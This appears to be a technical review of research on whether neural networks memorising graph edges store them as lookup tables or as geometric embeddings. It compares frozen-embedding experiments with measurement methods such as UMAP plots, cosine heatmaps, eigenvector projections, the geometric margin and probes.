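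One-layer transformer and Mamba models also fitted the small graphs when their embeddings were frozen. For most of these graphs, the Mamba model's embeddings had only eight numbers, fewer than the number of nodes in the ring or the grid, so it could not rely on independent codes. But a single transformer or Mamba layer contains several weight matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues say they can be certain of associative storage only in TinyNN.

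### Later layers can build their own geometry

The ring of six nodes shows what can go wrong in a deeper network. Suppose the node embeddings are frozen as one-hot codes, and the first middle layer is a matrix with two rows and six columns, where each column holds one node's coordinates on the circle. Multiplying a one-hot code by this matrix selects that node's column, so every later layer receives exactly what a trained geometric embedding would have supplied. The network therefore stores the ring's full geometry in its first middle layer, even though the embedding table contains none of it.

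The same trick works with random codes as long as there are at least as many dimensions as nodes. It becomes much harder in larger graphs. The path-star graph with 10,000 arms of six nodes has 50,001 nodes, so at a width of 384 its embedding table holds about 19 million numbers. A single 384-by-384 matrix holds about 147,000, far too few to set every node's position independently. Several nonlinear layers have more capacity, but training would have to find the arrangement without being able to store it in the embedding table.

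Language models can learn well without trainable input embeddings. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) trained models of up to 0.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion tokens. Their frozen input embeddings came from images of the written characters, so they reflected how a token looked rather than what it meant. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had almost the same training loss curve as a matching model with trainable embeddings.

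Bochkov also reports a higher score for the frozen model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (22.29 against 11.37). Both scores are below the 25 expected from guessing among four options, so the difference is poor evidence of better reasoning. The loss curves are more useful because they show that later layers can make up for an uninformative input table, though not whether they do so with a geometry, a lookup table or both. If a deep network succeeds with frozen embeddings, the next step is to examine its later layers.

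### Whether a table fits the large graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also argue that their large networks are large enough to store the edges in a table. The 10,000-arm graph has 50,000 edges, or 100,000 counting both directions. Nichani and colleagues showed that a matrix between random embeddings of width *d* can store about *d*² associations, which is about 147,000 for a width of 384.

That margin is narrow for a result that ignores logarithmic factors. In a table made by adding up outer products, each stored edge adds noise of about 1/384, with a random sign, to an unrelated score. Over 100,000 edges the noise grows to √100,000/384, or about 0.82, while a true neighbour scores 1. With some 50,000 wrong candidates, thousands would outscore the right answer by chance. To keep the noise low enough, a single matrix of this kind could store only roughly 7,000 edges.

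The argument is much stronger for the whole network, which has 12 layers. Nichani and colleagues proved that a feed-forward layer with *m* hidden units can store about *md* associations, again up to logarithmic factors. When they trained such layers to store *N* associations, *md* had to grow in proportion to *N* log *N*. If the constant is about one, 100,000 edges need an *md* of about 1.15 million. With the usual hidden width of four times the embedding width, two of the 12 feed-forward layers would be just about enough.

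The assumptions behind this calculation don't hold for the root. The theorem for a single matrix assumes that no two inputs share an answer, and Nichani and colleagues consider only facts with one correct answer. In the path-star graph, 10,000 nodes share the root as a neighbour, and the root has 10,000 neighbours. These connections make up 20,000 of the 100,000 directed edges.

The edges leading out of the root are especially hard to represent when the embeddings are both tied and frozen. To list the root's neighbours correctly, the network must output a 384-dimensional vector whose dot product with each of 10,000 random codes is higher than with any of the other 40,000. This means separating two random sets of points with a flat boundary, which in 384 dimensions is feasible for around a thousand points, but here there are 50,000. Extra middle layers don't help because the final comparison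 is always with the same frozen codes. If the embeddings are trainable, training can easily solve the problem by giving all of the root's neighbours a common component.

So the network has more than enough room to store most of the graph as a table, but freezing tied embeddings makes one part of the graph impossible to store exactly. This should matter less for finding paths, where the network only has to output one of the root's neighbours at a time.

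### The frozen path-star run

Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the token embeddings of their 12-layer transformer to find out which abilities disappear, then trained it on the path-star task. The model never learned the task, even though they searched over the training settings and trained for up to 50,000 epochs. With trainable embeddings, accuracy began to improve within a couple of thousand epochs.

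They point out that success would have been ambiguous, because the network might have built a geometry in a later layer or learned to chain lookups after all. The failure is easier to interpret but still has two plausible readings.

The first, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues favour, is that the network stored the edges as a table and could not learn to chain the lookups. An ordinary transformer uses each layer once per token, so a four-step chain from leaf to first node needs the child-to-parent table at four successive depths. Each copy would hold 40,000 pairs, which by the estimate above fits in one feed-forward layer, so there should be enough room for the chain. But training on single edges does not reward the network for making the extra copies.

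The other reading is that freezing damaged something besides the geometry. Freezing removed about 19 million trainable parameters, almost half of the network's total if the feed-forward layers have the usual width. It also fixed the output codes, because the embeddings were tied. A network that had trouble storing the edges would fail at paths too, and the account of this run doesn't include the number of edges the frozen network recalled.

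Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the result preliminary evidence, which seems right. The first reading would be much more convincing if a frozen network recalled every edge it needed and could follow a chain while writing down each node, but still failed when it had to name the first node immediately. Widening the frozen network to restore the lost parameters would also help.

### What a table costs in width

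Ravfogel and colleagues measured the disadvantage of frozen embeddings more carefully. Instead of graph edges, they used facts in which a named relation links a subject to an answer. Their main experiment had 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. Each relation matched subjects to answers at random and one to one, so no fact could be worked out from the others. With 16 relations, the network had to memorise 65,536 facts.

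The experiment used a one-layer transformer with embedding widths from 32 to 768 and three random seeds per setting. With trainable embeddings, a width of 128 was enough for perfect recall at every number of relations. With frozen input embeddings, the network needed a width of 512 to memorise all 16 relations. The frozen network recalled 7% of the facts at a width of 128 and 55% at 256, while the trainable one recalled 59% at a width of 48 and 99% at 64.

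Ravfogel and colleagues then fixed the number of relations at eight and varied the number of subjects, *N*, from 128 to 32,768. For each *N* they searched for the smallest width at which the network recalled 95% of the facts.

| Embeddings | Hidden width of feed-forward layer | Growth of required width | Effect of doubling *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 64, or 4 × embedding width | Proportional to log *N*, plus a constant | Adds a fixed amount |
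| Frozen | 64 | Roughly *N* | Doubles the width |
| Frozen | 4 × embedding width | Roughly √*N* | Multiplies the width by about 1.4 |

The number of weights explains these patterns. A frozen network has to store most of the facts in its feed-forward layer. With 64 hidden units, that layer's weight count grows in proportion to the embedding width *d*, so twice as many facts need twice the width. With 4*d* hidden units, it grows with *d*², so the width only has to grow with the square root of the number of facts. The earlier rule, with its constant again set to one, predicts that 65,536 facts need a width of about 430, which fits the finding that 256 was too narrow and 512 was enough.

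Trainable embeddings gain capacity without getting wider, because each new subject adds its own row of numbers. A row only has to identify one answer per relation, and identifying one of *N* answers takes log₂ *N* bits. With *R* relations, a row therefore needs about *R* log₂ *N* bits, so the width grows with log *N*. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a width of 6*R* log *N* + 1 suffices. That width is 800 or more for the main experiment, which has 16 relations, so gradient descent found a far more compact arrangement than the proof's.

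Much of the saving in width comes from storing facts in the embedding table instead of the feed-forward layer. The total number of weights still falls, but proportionally less than the number in the feed-forward layer. The network with trainable embeddings has about 1.2 million weights in its feed-forward layer and two embedding tables at a width of 128, while the one with frozen embeddings trains about 4.2 million in its feed-forward layer and output table at a width of 512.

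The measured network size needed to store a table also depends on the training method. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) compared how many associations different optimisers store in a matrix between fixed random embeddings. After one step, Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of an update across directions, stored far more than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Over many steps, both approached the theoretical limit at similar speeds. A network with frozen embeddings that fails to store all the associations may therefore just need more training or a different optimiser. Ravfogel and colleagues trained for up to 15,000 steps with AdamW, so their thresholds apply to that training setup.

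Frozen embeddings require a wider network, which can also confound a test of reasoning. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks of width 256 on questions that combined one, two or four facts about 2,048 subjects. With frozen embeddings, accuracy collapsed in almost every setting, even when the networks wrote out each intermediate answer. They could solve only single-fact questions with very few relations. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that trainable embeddings are essential for efficient multi-hop reasoning. But the networks also failed at single-fact questions when there were more relations, so the result is better evidence about storing facts than about chaining them. The frozen path-star run could have the same problem.

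### Freezing one table or two

Freezing tied embeddings fixes both the input and output codes, but Ravfogel and colleagues used separate tables and froze only the input one. Their control is therefore weaker than it may appear, because training can still organise the output table around the frozen input codes.

With a single relation, for example, the output vector for each answer could copy the frozen code of the matching subject. The correct dot product would be one and all the others close to zero, so the network would not need a middle layer to store the facts. The required width would grow only with log *N*. This could in principle extend to several relations if the middle layer passed on a different part of the subject's code for each.

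Noroozizadeh and colleagues prove that a network with no middle layer can store any graph if its two tables are separate and have at least as many dimensions as the graph has nodes. One table holds one-hot codes and the other holds the rows of the adjacency matrix. Even with the first table frozen at random values, a single step of gradient descent on a simplified loss approximately finds this solution. So both tables have to be frozen to ensure that the edges are stored in the middle layers.

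The required width still grew as a power of *N* in the frozen experiments, which suggests that training made little use of the output table. Ravfogel and colleagues explain this growth with a theorem that assumes both tables are fixed, so it doesn't strictly cover their networks. Freezing both tables, then only the output table, would show how much each contributes.

The reverse experiment gives some idea of what an output table can do alone. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers of two-layer transformers at random values and trained only the embeddings. One task was addition modulo 199. When they trained only the output table, the network got 47.9% of the training examples right but only 0.4% of the test examples, which is about chance. When they also trained the token embeddings, it got every test example right. A trainable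 output table can therefore fit many training examples without generalizing to new ones.

Zhong and Andreas also had networks memorise a random answer for each pair of numbers from 1 to 512. A fully trained transformer stored 2.88 bits per parameter, while one with frozen middle layers stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. So embeddings aren't always the more efficient place to store facts. If the first number is the subject and the second is the relation, each subject has 512 relations, and *R* log *N* far exceeds the networks' 128 dimensions. Storing facts in the embeddings saves width only when each subject has few facts.

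### How to read each outcome

If a network with frozen embeddings recalls the edges, it may be possible to store them as a table, but the network with trainable embeddings need not do so. Trainable embeddings don't guarantee geometric storage either, as Reddy and colleagues found on chains and rings. In one TinyNN run by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the trainable embeddings stayed nearly orthogonal, and the network stored its ring as a table.

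| Result with frozen embeddings | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls all edges, with one linear trainable layer and both tables frozen | The architecture can store the graph as a table | The embeddings of the trainable network |
| Recalls all edges, with several trainable layers | The graph does not have to be in the input embeddings | Whether a later layer contains a geometry |
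| Does not recall all edges | A table is too costly at this width, or training was insufficient | Greater width, longer training, another optimiser |
| Recalls all edges but fails on unseen paths | Finding paths depended on trainable embeddings | Whether it can follow the path when it writes down each node |
| Recalls all edges and finds unseen paths | A later layer contains a geometry, or the network chains lookups | The vectors in the later layers |

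## Testing by measuring the embeddings

The direct way to find out whether a network has built a geometry in its embedding table is to compare its trained embeddings with the graph. Freezing the embeddings shows only what a network can do without such a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues make the comparison with 3D plots, heatmaps of cosine similarity, projections onto the graph's eigenvectors, and a score they call the geometric margin. Reddy and colleagues compare distances between internal vectors with distances in the graph. The ring of six nodes shows how all of these measurements can mislead.

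### Local and global geometry

Embeddings can reflect a graph's edges without reflecting its overall shape. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give the example of a line of nodes with the codes (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones. The first two nodes both have a 1 in the second position, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. The first and third have no 1s in the same position, so their similarity is 0, the same as for nodes 20 hops apart in a longer line.

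This is a local geometry, in which only neighbours are similar. In a global geometry, similarity keeps changing with distance. On the circle of six nodes, it falls from 0.5 at one hop to −0.5 at two and −1 at three.

The difference is partly one of degree. If the local codes continue around the six-node ring, F gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The table of dot products between the codes is then the adjacency matrix with 2 added to each diagonal entry, so the two have the same eigenvectors. The circle's two patterns account for 75% of the variance (the spread of the codes around their average). On a 60-node ring, they would account for only 7%, about twice the share for random codes. A probe of the leading directions could still recover the whole ring, but a plain dot product could not distinguish a node two hops away from one 20 hops away.

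### Three-dimensional plots

Plots of the embeddings are the most intuitive evidence, but also the easiest to overrate. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small networks on only the edges of their four tiny graphs, and plotted the embeddings once each node's neighbours ranked highest in the output. The plots for the transformer, the Mamba model and the linear TinyNN all have a recognisable geometry.

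These plots use UMAP, a program that reduces many dimensions to two or three. UMAP first builds a new graph by linking each point to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It then takes its starting positions from the slowly changing Laplacian eigenvectors of this new graph, as Yang (2026) explains in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*. Finally, it pulls linked points together and pushes others apart.

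In the local ring codes, each node's two nearest points are its neighbours on the ring, so UMAP can rebuild the ring from them. UMAP starts its plot from the ring's slowly changing eigenvectors, which are the coordinates of a circle. Only nodes one hop apart have similar embeddings, so the plot's global shape comes from UMAP's calculation.

UMAP's output depends heavily on its starting positions. In examples from *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), UMAP preserved the global structure when it started from these eigenvectors but not when it started from principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Plotting the principal components would not solve the problem here, because the leading components of the local ring codes also form a circle.

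Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn about this false positive and treat the plots as a way to spot patterns and compare training settings. On the tiny graphs, the plots are the main evidence for a geometry in Mamba. The evidence is much better on the large path-star graphs, where the researchers also compared the embeddings directly.

### Cosine heatmaps

A cosine heatmap shows the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of nodes as a grid of colours. If the embeddings are arbitrary, the grid looks like noise. If they have a global geometry, similarity changes gradually with the number of hops between nodes.

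For the large path-star graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the embedding of each arm's leaf with the embedding of the first node after the root on every arm. In their heatmap, each row is a leaf and each column is a first node, so the diagonal holds the pairs from the same arm. The diagonal stands out clearly in both the transformer and Mamba, which means that a leaf's embedding is closer to that of the first node on its own arm than to those on other arms.

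When the networks train only on edges, the diagonal remains and is much stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. This is the best direct evidence that training on single edges can produce a global geometry. The leaf and first node are at least three hops apart on these graphs and never appear together in an edge example. Purely local codes would give them a similarity of zero, so the heatmap would have no diagonal.

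The comparison doesn't show that similarity falls steadily along an arm, because a component shared by all the nodes on an arm would produce the same diagonal. But such a component is enough for a network to choose the right arm, so the heatmaps fit well with the success on unseen paths.

The tiny graphs give some evidence that similarity changes gradually. In the transformer trained on the ring of 15 nodes, similarity decreases step by step towards the opposite side of the ring. The heatmaps for the other three graphs also show structure that their adjacency matrices lack. The pattern is cleaner in a Node2Vec-style model, which has no middle layer and scores a pair of nodes only by the dot product of their embeddings.

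Embeddings can have a global geometry even when their similarity heatmap resembles the adjacency matrix. In the local ring codes, the leading directions contain the circle, but the weaker directions cancel its effect on the similarity between nodes more than one hop apart.

Another false negative arises when all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a pretrained language model, so a heatmap of their similarities would be almost one colour. These were running states, not the embeddings of a small network trained on a graph, but the same problem could arise when looking for a geometry in later layers. More generally, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a study of bias tests for word embeddings, explains that a few high-variance directions can dominate cosine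 similarity and hide differences in the others.

Subtracting the average vector from every embedding helps when the embeddings share a large common component. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* also applies whitening, which rescales the directions so that all have equal variance. Whitening would be a mistake in a test for geometric storage because it removes the unequal variance that distinguishes geometric embeddings from random codes. If there are at least as many dimensions as nodes and the embeddings are linearly independent, full whitening makes every pair of nodes equally distant, which erases the geometry.

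### Projections onto the graph's eigenvectors

Since a geometry gives some of the graph's patterns more length than others, one can measure those lengths directly. Let **V** be the embedding table, with one row per node, and let **e**ᵢ be an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, scaled to length one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compute

‖**V**ᵀ**e**ᵢ‖ / ‖**V**ᵀ**e**₁‖.

The product **V**ᵀ**e**ᵢ is the sum of the embeddings, each weighted by its node's value in pattern *i*, and the double bars give the length of that sum. The flat pattern is excluded, so **e**₁ is the first of the slowly changing patterns.

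On the six-node ring, one-hot codes score 1 for every pattern. The circle scores 1 for the two one-wave patterns and 0 for the rest. The local codes score 1 for the one-wave patterns, 0.58 for the two-wave patterns and 0 for the alternating pattern. The skew towards slow patterns therefore varies in degree, which a plot tends to hide.

The measurement requires the full graph, so it suits synthetic tasks better than language models. It also needs a comparison with random codes, because the projections of random codes are only roughly equal in length. With eight-dimensional embeddings, like those of the Mamba model on the ring of 15 nodes, chance alone makes the lengths vary by about a quarter. Patterns with the same eigenvalue should be combined, since any mixture of them is an equally valid eigenvector.

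### Zigzags

Some trained embeddings put neighbours far apart and nodes two hops away close together. These embeddings zigzag when plotted along a path through the graph, and neighbours can have negative cosine similarity. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the zigzags to the negative eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. On the six-node ring, the most negative eigenvalue is −2, and its eigenvector alternates in sign from each node to the next.

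The nodes on the circle can have this pattern as a third coordinate, which is +1 for A, C and E and −1 for B, D and F. With **Λ** = diag(1, 1, −1), the network subtracts the product of two nodes' third coordinates from their score. Neighbours have third coordinates of opposite sign, so their score rises by 1, while a node's scores with itself and with nodes two hops away fall by 1.

| Distance | Itself | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
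|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the circle alone | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Change from the third coordinate | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Each node's two neighbours now have the highest scores, so the network retrieves every edge. With the circle alone, each node's highest score was with itself. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number now brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, which the circle alone did not allow. Training produces zigzags because they lower the loss this way.

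The network must also be able to reverse the sign. A Node2Vec-style model with tied embeddings cannot, because its score for a node with itself is a sum of squares. An extra coordinate can only raise that score, and giving neighbours opposite signs makes them less likely answers. With untied embeddings, the input table can hold +1 where the output table holds −1. In a tied network with a middle layer, that layer can reverse the sign. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw zigzags in the last two cases, especially in multi-layer networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

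Self-edges are training examples where a node is a correct answer to itself. Adding them removes most of the need for a zigzag, because the network no longer has to lower each node's score for itself. Self-edges also add 1 to every eigenvalue, just as letting the walker stay put did. The alternating pattern's eigenvalue goes from −2 to −1, and the circle's goes from 1 to 2.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this with TinyNN on the ring of 15 nodes. A pattern cannot alternate perfectly around an odd ring, but the ring's most negative eigenvalue is still −1.96, and adding self-edges raises it to −0.96. With self-edges, the heatmap became smooth and the projections moved towards the slow patterns. This supports their explanation well. But as a diagnostic, the test requires training a second network on different data, so it can't establish what the first network contained.

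They count zigzags as geometric storage but call this form bipartite, after graphs whose nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups. The alternating coordinate records which group a node belongs to. It is unclear whether bipartite storage helps with any kind of reasoning.

### The geometric margin

The geometric margin tests whether the embeddings can retrieve the edges once the middle layer can no longer act as a general lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues define it for TinyNN, which has a single middle matrix **W**. They find the main directions of the embeddings, rewrite **W** in terms of those directions, and set every entry off the diagonal to zero. The remaining matrix can stretch, shrink or flip a direction but cannot connect it to another. With the scores *f* from this reduced network, the margin is

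min over *u* of [ lowest *f*(*u*)[*w*] among neighbours *w* − highest *f*(*u*)[*v*] among non-neighbours *v* ].

A positive margin means that every true neighbour outscores every other node. The margin for the extended ring is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. Two of the TinyNN runs on the ring of 15 nodes used different starting values and learning rates. The margin was 7.87 in the run that reached a geometric solution and −0.75 in the run whose embeddings were nearly orthogonal.

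A negative margin is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the reduced network keeps the diagonal from training and another diagonal might have worked. For example, the bare circle maps the ring perfectly, but its margin is −0.5 because each node's score with itself is higher than its scores with its neighbours.

A positive margin doesn't prove that the geometry is global. With a suitable diagonal, the local ring codes give neighbours a score of 0.67 and every other node at most 0.33. The size of the margin depends on the scale of the scores, so a margin of 7.87 in one network can't be compared with 1.5 in another. Exactly orthogonal codes of equal length cause a different problem because they have no main directions. If one chose the graph's eigenvectors as the directions, the reduced network would keep the whole lookup table.

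### Distances in the embeddings and in the graph

Reddy and colleagues measure geometry more literally. For each pair of nodes, they take the straight-line distance between the two vectors, *d*ᴱ, and the smallest number of hops between the nodes, *d*ᴳ. They then compute several scores, including these three:

- **Rank correlation** replaces each set of distances with ranks and computes the correlation between the ranks. It is 1 if both give the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.
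- ***R*²** is 1 − Σ(*d*ᴱ − *d̂*ᴱ)² / Σ(*d*ᴱ − *d̄*ᴱ)², where *d̂*ᴱ is the prediction from the best straight-line fit to hop distance and *d̄*ᴱ is the average. It is the share of the variation in embedding distance that the line explains.
- **Distortion** is the largest value of *d*ᴱ/*d*ᴳ divided by the smallest. It is 1 if every hop adds the same distance.

The table applies these scores to four sets of codes for the six-node ring.

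| Codes | Cosine at 1, 2 and 3 hops | Variance in the circle's patterns | Rank correlation | *R*² | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0, 0, 0 | 40% | Undefined | Undefined | 3.0 |
| Local | 0.5, 0, 0 | 75% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Circle | 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.5 |
| Circle with alternating coordinate | −0.25, 0.25, −1 | 50% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.6 |

The last row is a serious false negative. Two of the three coordinates map the ring perfectly, and the network retrieves every edge, yet the rank correlation is only 0.11. With the third coordinate included, neighbours are 2.24 apart and nodes two hops away are only 1.73 apart. The effect is weaker on larger rings, and the same construction would score about 0.5 with 60 nodes, but a trained network can have several zigzag directions like the third coordinate.

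On rings with an even number of nodes, one can work around this by scoring pairs an odd number of hops apart separately from pairs an even number of hops apart. Within each group, the alternating coordinate adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it no longer affects the ranking.

The local codes show the opposite error. They score 0.91 on the small ring because it has only three possible distances, so getting the neighbours right determines most of the order. On a ring of 60 nodes, they would score 0.31.

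The same problem affects the small-world graph that Reddy and colleagues used, a 60-node ring with extra local links and some randomly redirected edges. Codes that only place neighbours closer together than other pairs would score about 0.2 if the other pairs were ordered randomly, and about 0.45 if they were all tied. A score of 0.3 could therefore come from local geometry alone, but the transformer scored 0.63, which is above that range and is reasonable evidence of something more.

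Their results also show that zero is the wrong baseline, because a lookup table that shared no parameters between nodes still scored 0.206 on the small-world graph. One likely reason is that nodes with some of the same neighbours have similar rows in such a table, and on this graph neighbours often have neighbours in common. On the six-node ring, the rows for A and C overlap because both nodes neighbour B, but the rows for A and B, which are neighbours, do not overlap, so the rows of the adjacency matrix would score −0.30.

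Reddy and colleagues take their main scores from the final layer. Vectors there must produce the right answers, so they resemble each other when their answers overlap. On the small-world graph, the average rank correlation was 0.50 in the token embeddings, 0.39 after the first layer and 0.63 after the final layer. A final-layer score is therefore not directly comparable with a heatmap of token embeddings.

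Edge direction can also distort the comparison. In a one-way ring of 60 nodes, the hops from one node to another and back add up to 60, while the distance between their embeddings is the same both ways. If a test includes every pair in both orders, the rank correlation is therefore exactly zero for any embeddings. The low scores on rings have another cause too, because a version with edges in both directions scored only 0.152. That version could still contain zigzags, which a distance test alone would not reveal. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may miss other kinds of organisation.

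Distortion is the least useful of the three scores for telling the two kinds of storage apart. If all the codes are equally far apart, distortion equals the longest hop distance in the graph. Their one-way ring has a longest hop distance of 59 and a reported distortion of 61.9, about what a lookup table would give. But a low value may only mean that the graph is small. Distortion also depends on only two pairs, so a single outlier can change it a lot.

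They also used two scores that measure only neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness falls when nodes that are close in the embedding space are not neighbours in the graph, and continuity falls when graph neighbours are far apart in the embedding space. Chance is about 0.5 on both. The one-way ring scored 0.56 and 0.57, and the small-world graph scored 0.95 and 0.94. These scores detect local geometry well, but they cannot show that the geometry is global, and zigzags would lower them too.

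### What a probe can establish

A probe can recover information that a distance test misses. A linear probe predicts each target coordinate as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. For the extended ring, it could give the embedding's third coordinate zero weight and recover the circle.

But a linear probe can succeed even if the embeddings have no geometric structure. In a wide enough network, random codes are almost always linearly independent, so the probe can fit any coordinates assigned to them. On the ring of 15 nodes, a perfect fit to TinyNN's 512-dimensional embeddings would therefore not be evidence of geometry. To provide such evidence, the probe has to predict the positions of nodes it was not fitted to.

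Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found a related problem in networks with continuous inputs. They passed points in a square through an untrained network with random weights. When the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the points almost perfectly, even those not used to fit the probe. Testing a probe on held-out examples is therefore not always enough, and an untrained network is a useful control.

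They also propose running the prediction in reverse, from the known coordinates to the network's vectors, to measure how much of the vectors' variance the coordinates explain. In networks of width 1,024, the coordinates explained 99% of the variance after training with weight decay and about 20% with random weights, while the ordinary probe scored almost perfectly on both. For the ring, this reverse score is the share of variance in the circle's patterns, which the table above gives as 40% for one-hot codes and 100% for the circle. The 40% is high only because the ring is so small, and with 60 nodes it would be 3.4%.

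Two networks can also behave identically but have different distances between their vectors. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, two networks that have final layers of the same width and always produce the same scores have final vectors that differ only by an invertible linear map (plus a constant shift if the output has biases). Such a map can change distances by stretching some directions and shrinking others.

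If we shrink the third coordinate of the extended ring from ±1 to ±0.1 and change the last entry of **Λ** from −1 to −100, every score stays the same, but the rank correlation rises from 0.11 to 1. Distance tests therefore depend on the scale that training happened to give each direction. A linear probe without a penalty on large weights would recover the circle equally well before and after the change.

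A sound probe shows only that the information is present, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that later computation may never use it. The geometric margin, by contrast, changes the network and checks the answers, but it covers only edges and a network with one middle matrix. For a large transformer, one could remove the leading graph patterns from the embeddings and see whether the model still finds unseen paths. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions would be the control. This test would still not fully separate associative from geometric storage, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to do so in a deep network.

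### An order for the tests

When the graph is known, it makes sense to start with the measurements that depend least on a particular kind of geometry:

1. Check that the network recalls the edges. Otherwise, a missing geometry may only mean that training failed.
2. Project the token embeddings onto all the graph's eigenvectors and compare the result with random codes of the same width. This can reveal both slow patterns and zigzags. If the lengths are about equal, repeat the test on later layers before concluding that storage is associative.
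3. If there are zigzags, examine the slow patterns separately. A second network trained with self-edges can help confirm the cause.
4. Subtract the average embedding and plot cosine similarity against the number of hops. If similarity changes only at the first hop, the geometry may be local. If it keeps changing, the geometry is global.
5. Compute the rank correlation and compare it with the scores of an untrained network, a lookup table and local codes on the same graph.
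6. For a network with one linear middle layer, compute the geometric margin. For a deeper one, remove the leading patterns and repeat the test on unseen paths.
7. Draw the 3D plots last, to illustrate a result that the other measurements already support.

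## Which graphs and training settings give which result

The two main studies of edge memorisation report different results for rings, which are among the simplest graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a geometry in transformers, Mamba models and linear networks trained on a ring of 15 nodes. Reddy and colleagues found almost no geometry in transformers that perfectly recalled a ring of 60 nodes, and they got the same result with chains. Both studies trained networks on single edges, so the difference must come from the graphs, the training settings or the measurements.

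### Results by type of graph

Reddy and colleagues trained transformers with eight layers and a width of 128 for 10,000 epochs, using ten random seeds. They used rings, chains, small-world graphs, and 3-regular graphs, which are random graphs where every node has three edges. They also tried a star, but its edges are one-way, so no path is longer than one hop and there are no different distances to rank.

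The table gives the rank correlation between hop distance and distance in the final layer. Edges in the small-world graph always ran both ways. In the other graphs, they ran one way unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Version | Ring | Chain | 3-regular | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (60 nodes, width 128) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Width 32 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
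| Width 256 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 16 nodes, width 32 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 150 nodes, width 384 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Loss that weights all neighbours equally | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Walks of eight nodes (3-regular edges both ways) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Encoder-decoder transformer | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| All edges both ways | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

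Rings and chains score low in every row, and only training on edges in both directions raises their scores noticeably above zero. The 3-regular graph's score varies much more. It falls by more than half as the width grows from 32 to 256, and under the equal-weight loss it matches the small-world graph's score. The drop at 150 nodes is hard to interpret because the network was also three times as wide.

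Architecture made little difference on the small-world graph as long as nodes shared some parameters. An eight-layer network without attention scored 0.57, a two-layer feed-forward network 0.62, and an embedding table followed by one linear layer 0.55. All three scored about zero on the chain.

The one-way rings and chains had no visible geometry in any earlier layer either. The chain's score was at most 0.04 at every depth, and the ring's peaked at 0.08 after the third layer.

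The chain is a fair test of whether the codes reflect distance, and the result is negative. The score leaves out pairs with no route between them, so each pair on a one-way chain counts once, and codes in a straight line would score 1. The one-way ring is harder to judge, because counting every pair in both orders forces its score to zero. The reported scores vary slightly between runs, so Reddy and colleagues probably counted each pair once. If they used numerical order, a perfect circle would score about 0.75, so 0.04 would still be very low.

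### Does symmetry prevent a geometry?

Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to interchangeable nodes. A symmetry of a graph is a way of rearranging its nodes that leaves the edges unchanged. A one-way ring of 60 nodes has 60 symmetries, one for each rotation, so many arrangements of the embeddings fit the training data equally well. The researchers argue that nothing pushes the network towards an arrangement that reflects distance. On this account, the geometry of a small-world graph is recoverable because random rewiring gives its nodes distinct roles.

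The problem with this argument is that a symmetry never changes the distance between two nodes. If a network has arranged its codes in a circle and we shift every code by one node, the new arrangement fits the edges just as well and has the same rank correlation with hop distance. Symmetry only leaves open which of these circles the network learns. The real alternative to a circle is a lookup table, and asymmetric graphs have lookup tables too.

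Symmetry helps explain why circles form in some settings. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) studies groups of words, such as the months, in which the distance in time between two words mainly determines how often they occur together. It derives wave-shaped patterns in the embeddings from this regularity and finds similar patterns in language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves a more general result that covers other kinds of symmetry. Circles are the case where the symmetry is a rotation.

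*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. If the similarity of two codes depends only on their separation around a ring, each row of the similarity table is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, and a sine and cosine of the same frequency together trace a circle.

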